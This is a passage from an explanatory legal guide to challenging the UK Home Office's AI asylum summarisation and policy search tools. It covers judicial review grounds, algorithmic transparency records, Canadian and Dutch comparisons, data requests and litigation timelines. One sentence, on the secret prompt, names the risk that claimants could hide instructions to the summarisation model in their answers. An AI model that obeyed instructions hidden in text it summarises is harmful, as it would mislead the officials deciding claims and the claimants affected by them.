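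However, officials do not have to disclose every internal note. The Home Office would say that the summary only repeats what Mr Idris told them, and that he can already see and correct the transcript. This is a fair answer if the summary is accurate. If it is not, he has a strong case but may never know it.

### Surrendering the decision to the tool

An official must use her own judgment when exercising a power. In Lavender (1970) the housing minister refused a company permission to dig for gravel on farmland. His policy was to refuse such applications if the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. A related rule, from British Oxygen (1970), allows a public body to have a policy as long as it is willing to listen to someone who argues for an exception.

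Officials can still take advice, from a colleague or from software. Evidence that the official repeated the tool's word "vague" would not prove that she had surrendered her decision, because she may have read the transcript and agreed. Mr Idris would need further evidence, such as guidance that officials must never depart from the tool's assessment, or a record showing that she closed the file four minutes after opening it.

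He would rarely have such evidence. The ground is more promising against ratings, because an official who cannot see how the tool reached a score has little basis for disagreeing with it. Sales thinks that where the law gives an official discretion, running an automated system without that official's oversight may be unlawful, and that AI may have to remain an aid, for example by flagging cases for closer attention.

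### The barristers' opinion and the government's answers

The opinion is legal advice commissioned by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the tools, and not a court ruling. The barristers relied on what the Home Office had made public by February 2026, two months before all caseworkers got the summarisation tool. Open Rights Group's headline called the Home Office's use of AI "likely to be unlawful", but the barristers use that phrase only about the failure to tell claimants. *Home Office use of AI in asylum decision-making at significant risk*, published by Jackson's chambers, Doughty Street, refers instead to a "significant risk".

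The barristers begin with Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bars Britain from sending people to a country where they face a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment, and therefore requires a rigorous assessment of that risk. They argue that an assessment based on unreliable summaries would probably not be rigorous enough without proper safeguards. But they accept that officials may use AI if such safeguards exist and a person makes the final decision. They count a robust appeals process among the safeguards. The government would rely heavily on the appeals process, because most people who are refused asylum can put all their evidence to a tribunal. This argument would be weaker if the government's proposed new appeals body turned out to be less thorough.

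The barristers argue that the duty of inquiry requires the Home Office to do more than usual because so much is at stake. They say it should measure how often each tool is wrong, assess the tools' effect on decisions and the risk of bias, and keep monitoring them after rollout. They also want it to consider alternatives, such as a tool that indexes the transcript without rewriting it.

The government has a reasonable answer for the summarisation tool. Specialists checked its summaries in the pilot, as Norris told Parliament, and have since checked a sample in live use. Bot Mutiny reports that the department has also promised to publish updated evaluations. Under Balajigari, a court might well find this enough, even if the barristers would have designed better tests.

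The policy search tool is harder to defend. As far as the barristers could tell, the pilot measured whether caseworkers were confident in its answers, not whether the answers were right. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing the tool, but they had stopped by August.

Home Office specialists failed more than a fifth of the summaries sampled in the live checks, so the department can no longer say that it did not know about the errors. The barristers argue that once it has such results, it must rationally consider them when deciding whether to use the tool. This argument is stronger now than when they made it. The main reason for keeping the tool is that it saves time, but Electronic Immigration Network reports Open Rights Group's finding that monthly asylum decisions since April were about 42 per cent lower than a year earlier. That fall may have other causes,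 though the Home Office would have to show that it had considered them.

The barristers' most important concession, on overlooked evidence, is that "no issue would arise" if the official uses the summaries as an aid but properly considers all the source material. The government answers that it requires caseworkers to read all the evidence. Norris added that quality checks assess whether caseworkers have considered every document submitted in support of a claim.

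The barristers had written that they could see no clear guidance to this effect. But they quote a 2025 reply in which the Home Office said that decision-makers must still review the full transcript, so the dispute is about whether officials follow that rule. Like Illingworth, the barristers doubt that officials do, because the tool is meant to save reading time. A court would want evidence of what officials do, and the quality checks may not provide it, because a caseworker could consider every document the claimant sent in and still skim the interview transcript.

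The warning about mistakes of fact relies partly on the 9 per cent of pilot summaries that specialists rejected, but the Home Office can reply that no caseworker used those summaries.

The barristers are most confident about disclosure. They think claimants have a right to know that officials are using AI in their cases and how, and to see what it produced. Norris told Parliament that the Home Office gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this. The department had earlier explained that the summary is only an additional aid. That explanation would not satisfy a judge who had seen a summary containing a false contradiction, since the claimant is the person most likely to notice the error. A court could require the Home Office to disclose the summary before refusing a claim on credibility grounds, without accepting that every claimant has a right to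 know how the tools work.

To support the wider right, the barristers rely partly on a UNESCO recommendation and on the government's AI Playbook, under which departments should be open about their use of AI. They concede that the Home Office probably has no direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole. Norris said that the pilots predated the Playbook, but Alsherif and Deen reply that it came out before the full rollout of either tool.

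Two further arguments depend on statute. The barristers say that the Home Office will breach data protection law if the summaries contain inaccurate personal data, or if claimants cannot see and correct them. The law has an exemption for immigration control, but the barristers could not predict how it would apply here. They also say they cannot be satisfied that the department has met its equality duty, because it has not published its equality assessment. This argument is weaker, since an unpublished assessment may still be a good one. A claimant would do better to quote the Home Office's admission that the pilot was too small to test fully for differences between groups, and to compare that with Bridges. The department has also refused to disclose the tools' training data because the data belongs to the companies that made the tools, which is close to the excuse that failed in Bridges.

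The barristers understood caseworkers to be using the tools as aids while still exercising their own judgment, so they do not accuse officials of handing over their decisions to AI. They note that this could change as practice develops.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on any of these arguments about the two tools. In October, Open Rights Group called for the Home Office to suspend the tools and commission an independent audit, but did not mention a court claim. One obstacle to judicial review is that courts expect people to use their right of appeal first. A charity might do better by challenging the policy of not telling claimants about the tools, because a tribunal deciding whether one person is a refugee does not decide what the Home Office must disclose to everyone else.

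### Matching the error to the ground

Claimants can combine grounds, and often should, but one will usually fit better than the others.

| Error | Best ground | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| A false fact that a record disproves | Mistake of fact | The official relied on it |
| Important evidence missing from the summary | Failure to consider relevant evidence | The official did not consider it |
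| A damaging statement whose truth is in dispute | Unfair failure to disclose | The claimant had no chance to answer it |
| A judgment such as "vague" | Flawed reasoning | No evidence for it, or a serious error of logic |
| A rating based on an unsound method | Serious technical error | Expert evidence of the flaw |
| A tool that nobody tested properly | Duty of inquiry | No reasonable body would have thought it knew enough |
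| A tool that may work worse for some groups | Equality duty | The public body did not properly look into bias |
| Output that an official adopted without thinking | Surrender of discretion | The official made no independent decision |

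## What algorithmic transparency records reveal

Before a claimant can use any of these grounds, someone has to find out whether the public body uses an AI tool. The obvious place to look is a free register on GOV.UK, where public bodies describe their tools in a common format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). In February 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd called the ATRS the "primary mechanism" by which the government tells the public how AI systems use data. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) republishes her parliamentary answer.

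The government published the first version of the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, links the need for the standard to controversies that secrecy made worse, such as the one over the 2020 algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic. Few public bodies published records voluntarily. According to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), 53 of the 59 records on the register in May 2025 were less than a year old, so there had been about six a year earlier. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central government.

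### Which bodies and tools need a record

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to all government departments, and to agencies and other arm's-length bodies that deal with the public. The government applied it first to a group that included the Home Office. The policy does not cover councils, so Mrs Shah's council could use AI to summarise every badge application without publishing anything. Some councils publish records anyway. Camden has one for a tool that identifies tenants falling behind on rent.

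Police forces are also outside the policy. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to an information request lists only two police records. West Midlands Police submitted one, about an analysis of sexual convictions, but the policy did not require the force to disclose that its officers were also using Copilot.

Within central government, a tool needs a record if it deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision that affects them. The second test includes any tool that "meaningfully assists" the official. The tool does not have to use AI, and the duty starts when a department pilots it.

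One of the policy's examples of a tool that needs a record is a language model that summarises text from members of the public for officials who will then make decisions. The example concerns consultation responses, but a tool that summarises asylum interviews fits the description at least as well. Occasional use of Copilot to summarise meetings does not need a record. Using Copilot to look for evidence in someone's case is different because it could influence the decision. But a department can't publish records of uses it does not know about, and the borders inspector found asylum staff using ChatGPT and Copilot in ways the Home Office did not permit.

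The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act, so a department leaves out whatever it could lawfully refuse to release if someone requested the complete record. For example, it may be vague about a detail that would help people cheat a fraud detector. It should withhold the whole record only in the rare case where it could not even confirm that the tool exists. Under the policy, departments should also not apply the exemption for commercial secrets too broadly, because companies that sell such tools to the government should expect some openness.

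### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a single plain-language sheet for the general public. Tier 2, which a claimant's lawyer needs, has eight more sheets. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021) describes these as meant for specialist readers such as journalists, researchers and civil society groups.

The part of a record most useful for a legal challenge covers the decision itself. Under the official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the public body should explain where the tool enters the process, what it shows the official, how people review its output, what training they get and how someone can appeal. The suggested length for all of this is about 150 words. Elsewhere in the record, the body should give the role of the senior person responsible for the tool, list the alternatives it considered, and summarise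 or link to its impact assessments.

The guidance includes a fictional record for a council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 school places a year. Staff check the allocations before parents are told, and can overrule the algorithm. The council counts how often staff overrule it and how many appeals succeed. Real figures of this kind would be useful to a claimant. If officials had never overruled a tool in 3,000 decisions, a judge might reasonably wonder how carefully they were checking it.

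The guidance on transparency records lets each public body choose how to measure a tool's performance. A department could report only how confident its caseworkers were in the tool's answers, as the Home Office did for its policy search tool. According to the guidance, a body that has all the information to hand needs three to five hours to write a record, so the time it takes is a poor excuse for not having one.

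### Enforcement and coverage

No statute requires these records. When a peer asked in 2023 about making transparency a legal duty, the government replied that the ATRS was still maturing, according to Parallel Parliament. The government relies on its control of spending instead. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the minister Ian Murray says that a team seeking money for a tool covered by the policy must commit to publishing a record before it receives the money.

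The instructions to departments are weaker than that. Under *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), only teams whose spending requests officials have rated as high-risk or marked for closer control have to explain how they will comply. A team that answers "no" must give reasons, but this "will not lead to an automatic rejection". The instructions mention no penalty for a department that promises a record and never publishes it.

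Coverage has improved from a low base. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the register held only 33 records that January. *Designing transparency for government AI* puts the total at 125 in 2026, the latest available figure. Elena Hess-Rheingans, an official who worked on the rollout, told Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records".

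The Government Digital Service reports that by the end of 2025 it had published records for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March of that year, and that this gives "a full picture" of central government services. This overstates the coverage, which excludes arm's-length bodies, any tool that arrived after March 2025 and any tool that a department failed to identify. Murray told Parliament two months later that no central system counts all the AI tools in use, so nobody outside government can check the claim. The 125 records could cover most of the tools that need one or only a small fraction of them.

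### The visitor visa tool

Someone refused a visa to visit the UK can learn from the register that a computer sorts the applications. In December 2024 the Home Office published a record for the Complexity Application Routing Solution (Visits), or CARS(V). The tool uses what an applicant has declared to estimate how complex the application is likely to be, and routes it to staff accordingly. Officials still decide whether to grant the visa.

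She could learn from the record that the tool exists, what it is for and roughly what information it uses. She could not learn her own rating, because records contain nothing about individual applicants. She also could not find out whether the official who refused her saw the rating or took it as a warning. The short public summary refers to the applicant's "declared attributes" without listing them, and the exemptions policy allows the Home Office to keep such details vague if disclosing them would help people manipulate the tool.

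She has good reason to ask about nationality in particular. The Electronic Immigration Network (EIN) reports that CARS replaced the "Streaming Tool", which the Home Office suspended in 2020 after two campaign groups took legal action, saying it discriminated by nationality. If CARS also takes account of nationality, she might have an equality argument, but she would need the rules it applies and figures on how it treats different groups.

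Other public documents add to what the teacher can learn from the record. In Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), the minister Seema Malhotra says that CARS(V) does not use AI. The teacher would therefore waste her time arguing about AI-invented text, although the Home Office must still publish a record.

The best independent evidence is *An inspection of visa visit operations December 2022 to January 2023* (Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, 2023), which examined the tool when it was still called CARS. David Neal, then the borders inspector, thought it mostly worked well, but found that the Home Office did not routinely check whether it was effective. He also noted that the department had added ways of managing risk to the tool, so it did not measure only how much work an application would take. The Home Office (2023) issued new instructions to staff in May 2023, which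 may have fixed some of the problems he found.

None of this shows that the official got a fact wrong about the teacher. The record would help her most if the official had treated "complex" as a sign of dishonesty, because she could quote the Home Office's own description of what the tool measures. She would need to see the file to find out whether the official did that.

### The missing asylum records

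Mr Idris would find no algorithmic transparency record for either of the tools the Home Office uses in asylum cases. Neither had one when the barristers Allen, Masters and Jackson wrote their opinion in March 2026. Alsherif and Deen found the same in June, as did Open Rights Group on 12 October.

Both tools appear to need a transparency record, because the policy covers any tool that meaningfully assists a decision, and the Home Office justifies these tools by saying they save caseworkers about an hour on each claim. That makes it hard for the department to argue that the tools have no significant influence because caseworkers use them only to navigate the evidence. The argument is a little stronger for policy search, which resembles an internal search engine and does not process anything the claimant has said. But its answers about a country can decide whether an official thinks it is safe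 to send someone there.

Secrecy would not justify the absence of a record either. The Home Office has published an evaluation of the tools, and ministers have answered questions about them in Parliament, so the department cannot refuse to confirm that they exist. Under the policy, it should leave out any details that are too sensitive and publish the rest of the record.

Timing is also a weak excuse. The pilots came before the AI Playbook, but the government had made the ATRS compulsory in February 2024, three months before the first pilot began. The detailed rules on scope did not appear until that December, when the pilots were ending, but they had been public for at least six months by the time the Home Office gave either tool to all its caseworkers.

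Without a record, campaigners and MPs had to get the information piece by piece. Open Rights Group relied on eleven written questions and two letters from the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, and on six responses to freedom of information requests. The answers conflicted on what training caseworkers received, how mature the tools were and how the Home Office had tested them. A record would have obliged the department to give a single account, though perhaps not a complete one.

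The department has refused to release the prompt, the instructions that tell the summarisation tool what to include. An instruction to keep to the "main events", for instance, could explain why a summary left out a nine-day detention. The Home Office has also withheld information about staff training and how it tests the quality of the output. In June, Alsherif and Deen reported that it had not published a data protection impact assessment for either tool. By October it had disclosed assessments, but with parts blacked out.

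The government has given mostly general reasons in public for keeping the prompt secret, such as its practice of not telling claimants about its tools. The companies own the training data, but that ownership does not cover the prompt if the Home Office wrote it. The barristers could see "no obvious good reason" for the secrecy. Claimants already know that they should describe what happened to them clearly and in full, so it seems far-fetched to worry that they would shape their answers to suit the tool. A more serious worry is that someone could use the prompt to work out how to hide instructions to the model in their answers. That might justify withholding some of the wording, but not the general instructions about what a summary must contain.

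### Whether a department must follow the AI Playbook

The Government Digital Service's *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for using AI. These include understanding AI's limits, using it lawfully, keeping meaningful human control at the right stage, choosing the right tool for the job, being open, and having proper checks in place. The barristers who wrote a legal opinion for Open Rights Group described most of the principles as procedural steps rather than ethical ideals. They concluded that the Home Office was not following the Playbook in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was not. On openness, they cited the missing ATRS records, the secret prompt and the unpublished assessments.

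Breaching the Playbook is not unlawful in itself, because it is guidance that Parliament has not given legal force. The barristers based their claims of illegality on existing duties, such as fairness and the duty of inquiry, and used the Playbook as evidence of what those duties require in practice. For example, a department that skips a test the government recommends will find it harder to persuade a judge that no reasonable body would have thought the test necessary.

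A claimant might also try to rely on the rule that a public body must follow its own published policy unless it has a good reason not to. In Mandalia (2015), the Home Office had refused a student visa because the applicant's bank statements did not cover enough days. Its instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing documents in such cases, but they had not done so. The Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful.

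The Playbook is a less promising basis for that argument because much of it is broad advice about managing technology, whereas Mandalia concerned an instruction to caseworkers on how to handle a particular kind of application. The ATRS policy is more precise: departments "are required to publish" records. A court could still see it as an arrangement between departments that gives individuals no rights. Even if a judge enforced it, the natural remedy would be an order to publish the record or a declaration that the Home Office should have done so. Mr Idris would still have to show that the missing record made a difference to his refusal, and it is hard to see how he could.

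### Canada's directive

Canada's federal government goes further by requiring departments to tell the person affected. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to most federal departments. It covers systems that assist an official's judgment as well as those that replace it, so a department cannot avoid the directive just by having a person sign the decision.

Before using a system, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system's risk and places it at one of four levels. A level I system has little effect on people, and any effect is brief and reversible, while a level IV system can have very serious, permanent effects. From level II upwards, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary of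 it. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, which is a weakness in the scoring because they have some incentive to overrate their precautions. Level III starts just above 50 per cent of the maximum risk score, but a department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for precautions gets a 15 per cent reduction in its risk score. A system with a risk score of 55 per cent would therefore drop to level II, where the directive does not require a human to make the final decision.

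People affected by the more serious systems should find a plain-language notice that the department uses automation. If the department refuses them something, it must also give them a meaningful explanation, including the system's role, the information it used, the output it produced and the main reasons for the decision. The department must tell them how to challenge the result.

The requirement to explain the output would have helped Mrs Shah more than anything in the ATRS. If her council had been under a similar duty, it might have told her in its letter that a summary of her records mentioned an occupational therapist's assessment in March. She would have known at once that this was false. A vague explanation might not have helped, since some officials would be satisfied with "an AI tool summarised your medical evidence", and she could not have found the mistake from that.

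Like the ATRS, the directive is government policy, not a statute. It does not bind provinces or cities either, so someone in Mrs Shah's position who applied to a Canadian city for a parking permit could not rely on it.

### The Dutch register

The Netherlands opened a public algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The register's entries resemble ATRS records. They give an algorithm's purpose, its legal basis, the data it uses, the role of human staff, the risks, any impact assessments, and whether the algorithm is in development, in use or retired.

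The Dutch register would help someone like Mrs Shah mainly because it includes many municipalities, which make a large share of the decisions that affect people's daily lives. The entry on legal basis would also help a claimant's lawyer, because it commits the public body to naming the power under which it uses the tool. But the register has no equivalent of the Canadian explanation, so residents must know that the register exists, search for the right algorithm and guess whether it played a part in their case.

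The Dutch register has also had gaps. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that central government bodies had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, of which only 5 per cent were on the register. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half the systems. The auditors could measure the gap because they asked 70 public bodies what they were using and compared the answers with the register. By then the government had asked ministries to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, so coverage has probably improved since. The British government has published no comparable figure.

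### What a claimant can do with a record

A claim for mistake of fact concerns one decision, but a transparency record describes a whole system. If the Home Office published a record for the summarisation tool with the prompt, the failure rate and the results of every test, Mr Idris would learn that about a fifth of the sampled summaries had failed a check, but not whether his own summary left out his detention. For that he needs the summary itself, which he could try to get by requesting his personal data.

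The record would still give his solicitor a reason to make that request, since few people ask for an AI summary without knowing that one exists. A solicitor who knew that the tool processes every asylum interview could routinely ask for the summary and compare it with the transcript while there was still time to bring a claim. This early warning is probably the most useful thing a record can provide, and it requires only a few accurate sentences in Tier 1.

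A claimant can also cite a record to hold a department to its own account of how officials use a tool. If the record states that caseworkers read every transcript in full, and a computer log shows that a caseworker never opened Mr Idris's, the department can hardly dismiss the omission as normal practice. But the statement could help the department, because a judge may assume that officials generally follow their instructions. Public bodies can revise their records, so a careful lawyer would save a dated copy of the version that applied at the time of the decision.

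The parts of a record on performance and risk matter most for a claim about the duty of inquiry. If they mention only how much time the tool saves, a claimant can ask in the pre-action letter whether anyone measured its accuracy. An incomplete record does not prove that nobody measured it, but the department would then have a specific question to answer, and an evasive reply would support the claimant's case.

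Publishing a transparency record could make it harder for a claimant to get more time to bring a late claim. A claimant who discovers an AI error late will ask for more time on the ground that she could not have known about the tool. If a record had been on GOV.UK throughout, the government could reply that she, or at least her solicitor, should have looked. A court might not expect that of an asylum seeker without a lawyer, particularly if the record did not show whether the tool was used in her case. The Home Office cannot make this argument about its two asylum tools while it has no published record of them.

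## Obtaining the tool's output and proving the mistake

Whether or not the tool has a public record, Mr Idris needs the summary his caseworker read. He can ask for it in several ways, but all of them take time, and he must file his claim promptly and within three months of the refusal.

### Checking the decision letter

His solicitor can start with the refusal letter on the day it arrives. For every statement about what Mr Idris said, she should note the page of the transcript that supports it. A statement with no supporting page may be an error. She should also look for contradictions that nobody raised in the interview, and for precise details that mean nothing to him, such as a date he never gave. Tired officials make these mistakes too, so the mistakes do not prove that the official used a tool. But she can use them to decide what to ask about, and a statement that the transcript disproves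 may be enough for a claim alone.

She should then find and read every source the letter cites, because the letter may misreport a real document. This takes about an hour for a country policy note on GOV.UK, but longer when someone else holds the proof. Once Mrs Shah had seen the summary of her medical records, for example, she would need the occupational therapist's employer to confirm that nobody assessed her in March. If the employer insisted on a formal request for her records, she might wait a month.

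### Requesting the summary and its logs

The UK GDPR, the main data protection law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. A summary of Mr Idris's interview is personal data, so he can ask for it free of charge and without giving a reason. The Home Office must normally reply within one month, but it can take two more months if the request is complex or he has made several requests.

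Staff who answer a request for "my file" may send the transcript and the letter but not the summary, if they do not think of the summary as part of the file. His solicitor should therefore name the Asylum Case Summarisation tool and ask for every version of the summary, any changes or comments by the caseworker, the result of any quality check, and the logs of when staff opened the summary and the transcript. She should also ask for anything staff typed about him into Copilot or ChatGPT. According to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*, the tool's data is stored in Amazon's cloud, so the request should cover data that suppliers hold for the department.

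A precisely worded request also makes it harder for a department to justify an incomplete or late answer. Under section 78 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the department only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. Magrath's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lists that section as in force since 19 June 2025. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026*, the department can also pause the time limit for requests received since 5 February 2026 while it waits for clarification that it reasonably needs.

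The Home Office might argue that its logs are about its staff, not about Mr Idris. In Pankki S (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a bank's customer could find out when and why staff had looked at his data, but not normally who they were. British courts may consider that ruling but do not have to follow it. Following it would give Mr Idris what he needs, because whether the caseworker opened the transcript matters much more than her name.

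The department could also rely on the exemption for immigration control. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group point out that this applies only where disclosure would be likely to prejudice that control. The Home Office said in a 2022 policy that the exemption was not a blanket one and that staff must consider each case. It is hard to see how a man could undermine immigration control by reading a summary of his own words when he already has the transcript.

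If the department does not reply, he can complain to it, and it has had a statutory duty to deal with such complaints since 19 June 2026. He can then go to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), or ask a court to order a reply. None of this is likely to finish within three months. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accused the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and threatened to sue it.

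### Freedom of information and the pre-action letter

A claimant can use a freedom of information request to ask for facts about the system, such as the instructions given to the tool, the guidance for caseworkers and how long the department keeps summaries. Alsherif and Deen note that the Home Office has not published a standard operating procedure for either of its asylum tools, so a claimant can't otherwise know what caseworkers are supposed to record. The department has 20 working days to answer, or longer if it needs to weigh the public interest.

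In practice an answer can take much longer. In October 2025 Open Rights Group asked for technical documents and guidance on the two tools. It got an answer four months later, on 6 February 2026, after asking for an internal review and complaining to the ICO. The barristers found little of substance in the answer. The Home Office refused another request, which included a question about its missing transparency records, because answering all of it would have been too onerous. A government department can refuse a request if the work would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, so a claimant should ask a few narrow questions.

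The pre-action letter is the formal warning that a claim is coming, and the public body should normally reply within 14 days. That makes it the quickest way to get the summary, at least in theory, but the department's duty to hand anything over is weaker at this stage than under data protection law. The letter should identify each false statement, enclose the proof and invite the department to withdraw the decision. It should also ask:

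- Did any software produce text about this case that an official saw, and which software was it?
- What did the text say, in the version the official saw?
- When did the official open the summary, and when the transcript?
- Where did each disputed statement come from?
- How long does the department keep the summary and the logs, and will it preserve them until the case ends?

The first question does not ask whether AI "made" the decision, because a department can truthfully answer no. It also covers unofficial tools, which the department's lawyers may not know about, so the letter should ask them to check with the official personally. West Midlands Police gave Parliament the wrong answer about Copilot even though one of its staff knew where the invented match had come from.

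### The duty of candour and orders for disclosure

Once a claim is under way, the public body owes the court a duty of candour. It must explain its reasoning and all the facts relevant to the issues, even where this harms its case. Sales notes that if the body fails in this duty, the court can order it to pay costs.

The duty covers what is relevant, and a department that regards the summary as only a navigation aid may not think it relevant. Mr Idris should therefore say in his grounds that the caseworker relied on a false summary, or that he believes she did and why. The department's witness would then have to address this. The witness would take a risk by saying only that the caseworker considered "all the evidence" if her log recorded four minutes on a 50-page transcript.

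If the explanation is inadequate, the claimant can apply for an order to disclose documents, though such orders are unusual in judicial review. In Tweed (2006), a Northern Ireland case about restrictions on a parade, Lord Bingham warned that disclosure can be costly, slow, oppressive and unnecessary. Courts had traditionally refused to let claimants use disclosure to check a public body's evidence without some sign that it was inaccurate.

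But Tweed also relaxed that approach, and the court now asks whether disclosure is necessary to resolve the particular case fairly. Bingham said that a public body should ordinarily produce a document that was significant to its decision, because "any summary, however conscientiously and skilfully made, may distort". A claimant need not first show that the summary is wrong, which would usually be impossible without seeing the original. Bingham was discussing summaries in witness statements, but his reasoning applies easily to a department that describes an AI summary without producing it.

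### Whether the evidence arrives in time

Suppose the Home Office refuses Mr Idris on 1 September 2026. The letter cites "inconsistencies" in his account without listing them, so he needs the tool's summary to identify the mistake. His solicitor knows about the tool and acts quickly.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2026 | The Home Office refuses the claim |
| 4 September | The letter arrives |
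| 14 September | The solicitor sends the data request and the freedom of information request |
| 12 October | The freedom of information reply is due |
| 14 October | The summary and logs are due |
| 19 October | The solicitor sends the pre-action letter |
| 2 November | The reply to that letter is due |
| 16 November | The solicitor files the claim |
| 30 November | Last safe day to file |
| 9 December | The Home Office's summary grounds are due, if she served the claim on 18 November |
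| 14 December | The summary is due, if the Home Office took the two extra months |
| 14 January 2027 | The freedom of information reply arrives, if it takes as long as Open Rights Group's |
| 8 March 2027 | The Home Office's full evidence is due, if the judge gives permission on 1 February |

If everyone meets the normal time limits, Mr Idris gets the summary almost seven weeks before the last safe day. If the Home Office extends the time for his data request, the summary comes two weeks too late. He would also have a problem if he first saw a solicitor in late October, as many people would. Even without delays, the department's full account of what happened is not due until six months after the decision.

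The court rules forbid the two sides from agreeing to extend the time limit, and a pre-action letter does not pause it. Since the Court of Appeal's ruling in the Surrey case, waiting for documents that might improve the grounds is a poor excuse for delay. If the summary has not come by early November, his solicitor should file anyway. Without it, she could still argue that the Home Office unfairly gave him no chance to answer the inconsistencies, and she could ask to add mistake of fact when the summary arrives. A judge might refuse permission because the claim looks speculative.

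It would also be sensible to send a short pre-action letter on 14 September, asking only for the summary and a list of the inconsistencies. The reply would be due on 28 September, and a refusal to answer would help explain any later delay.

### Why the 2025 Act seldom applies

The law gives people extra rights when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote those rights, and most of it took effect on 5 February 2026. The new rules generally allow such decisions, which the old rules banned with some exceptions, but keep strict limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions. The old rules still apply to earlier decisions.

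Where the new rules apply, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. These rights would be very useful against a false summary. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* explains that, in the ICO's view, people should get information specific to their own case, including which aspects of it influenced the outcome. ("ADM" is short for automated decision-making.)

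But the rules cover only decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". A Home Office caseworker decides every asylum claim, and a council official refused Mrs Shah's badge, so both bodies would say that the rules do not apply to them. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance from March, suggests when they would be wrong. To be meaningfully involved, a person should review the decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the tool's limits, and consider the relevant data. This applies to every case, so spot checks are not enough.

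The official who refused Mrs Shah without opening her records did not consider the relevant data, so her lawyer could argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful. But the tool only wrote a summary, and the official drew the conclusion about the badge, so it is hard to say that the decision was automated at all. Her case would be much stronger if the tool had recommended refusal and the official had clicked "accept". The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that using generative AI to summarise a meeting is usually outside the rules, because in most cases it has no significant effect on anyone. A summary of an asylum interview can have a very significant effect, but the ICO does not discuss that example.

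Organisations also tend to overstate how much humans are involved in decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the regulator's finding that many employers called their recruitment software decision support, though there was often no meaningful human involvement in practice. A claimant can't assume the same of asylum caseworkers, who have to interview people and write reasons, but the finding is a good reason not to accept the label without evidence.

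The guidance may be more useful as a source of evidence, because the ICO wants organisations to record how the human took part in each decision. If the Home Office says that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved, Mr Idris can ask for the record of what his caseworker did. However, the guidance is still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, specifying what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, and they could use this power to settle the argument in the government's favour.

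A public body that falls outside these rules must still follow the rest of data protection law. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), notes that duties of transparency and human review will often still apply. For instance, Mr Idris has a right to see his summary whoever made the decision.

### Correcting a false summary

People can also require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines "inaccurate" as incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact. If Mr Idris said that the police detained him in 2022 and the summary says 2020, the summary is inaccurate. If it leaves out the detention, he can ask the Home Office to complete it, because the right also covers incomplete data. He could not make the department delete the word "vague", which is an opinion, but he could ask it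 to add a note that he disagrees.

The Home Office might reply that the summary is a historical record and accurately records what the tool wrote. That reply has some merit, since Mr Idris needs the original sentence as evidence. He should therefore ask the department to keep the sentence, mark it as wrong and attach the correction.

The right does not cover everything a caseworker reads. An answer from the policy search tool about prisons in Sudan is mostly not about the applicant, so he would have to challenge it in other ways.

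Correction would be most valuable before the decision, while the official could still change her mind. Correcting the date afterwards does not undo the refusal, whether or not it was lawful, and only a fresh decision or a court can do that. But the correction is also a written admission that the date was wrong, which would make it difficult for the department to argue in court that the fact was contentious.

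### Proving the mistake in court

The claimant must prove the mistake on the balance of probabilities, almost always from documents and written statements. If Mr Idris has the summary, the transcript and a letter that repeats the false date, those may be enough.

It is harder to prove what the caseworker read or believed. In McVey (2010) the High Court said that when written statements conflict and nobody has questioned the witnesses, the judge usually assumes that the public body's evidence is correct, unless the documents show that it cannot be. So if the caseworker states that she read the whole transcript, the court will normally accept this. A log showing that she had it open for half an hour would not disprove her statement, even if she only skimmed the important page.

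The court can allow cross-examination where justice requires it. Sales gives the example of a precedent fact, which the judge has to decide personally. A claimant who wants to question a caseworker about her reading should show the judge a specific conflict between her statement and a document, because a general suspicion about AI will not be enough.

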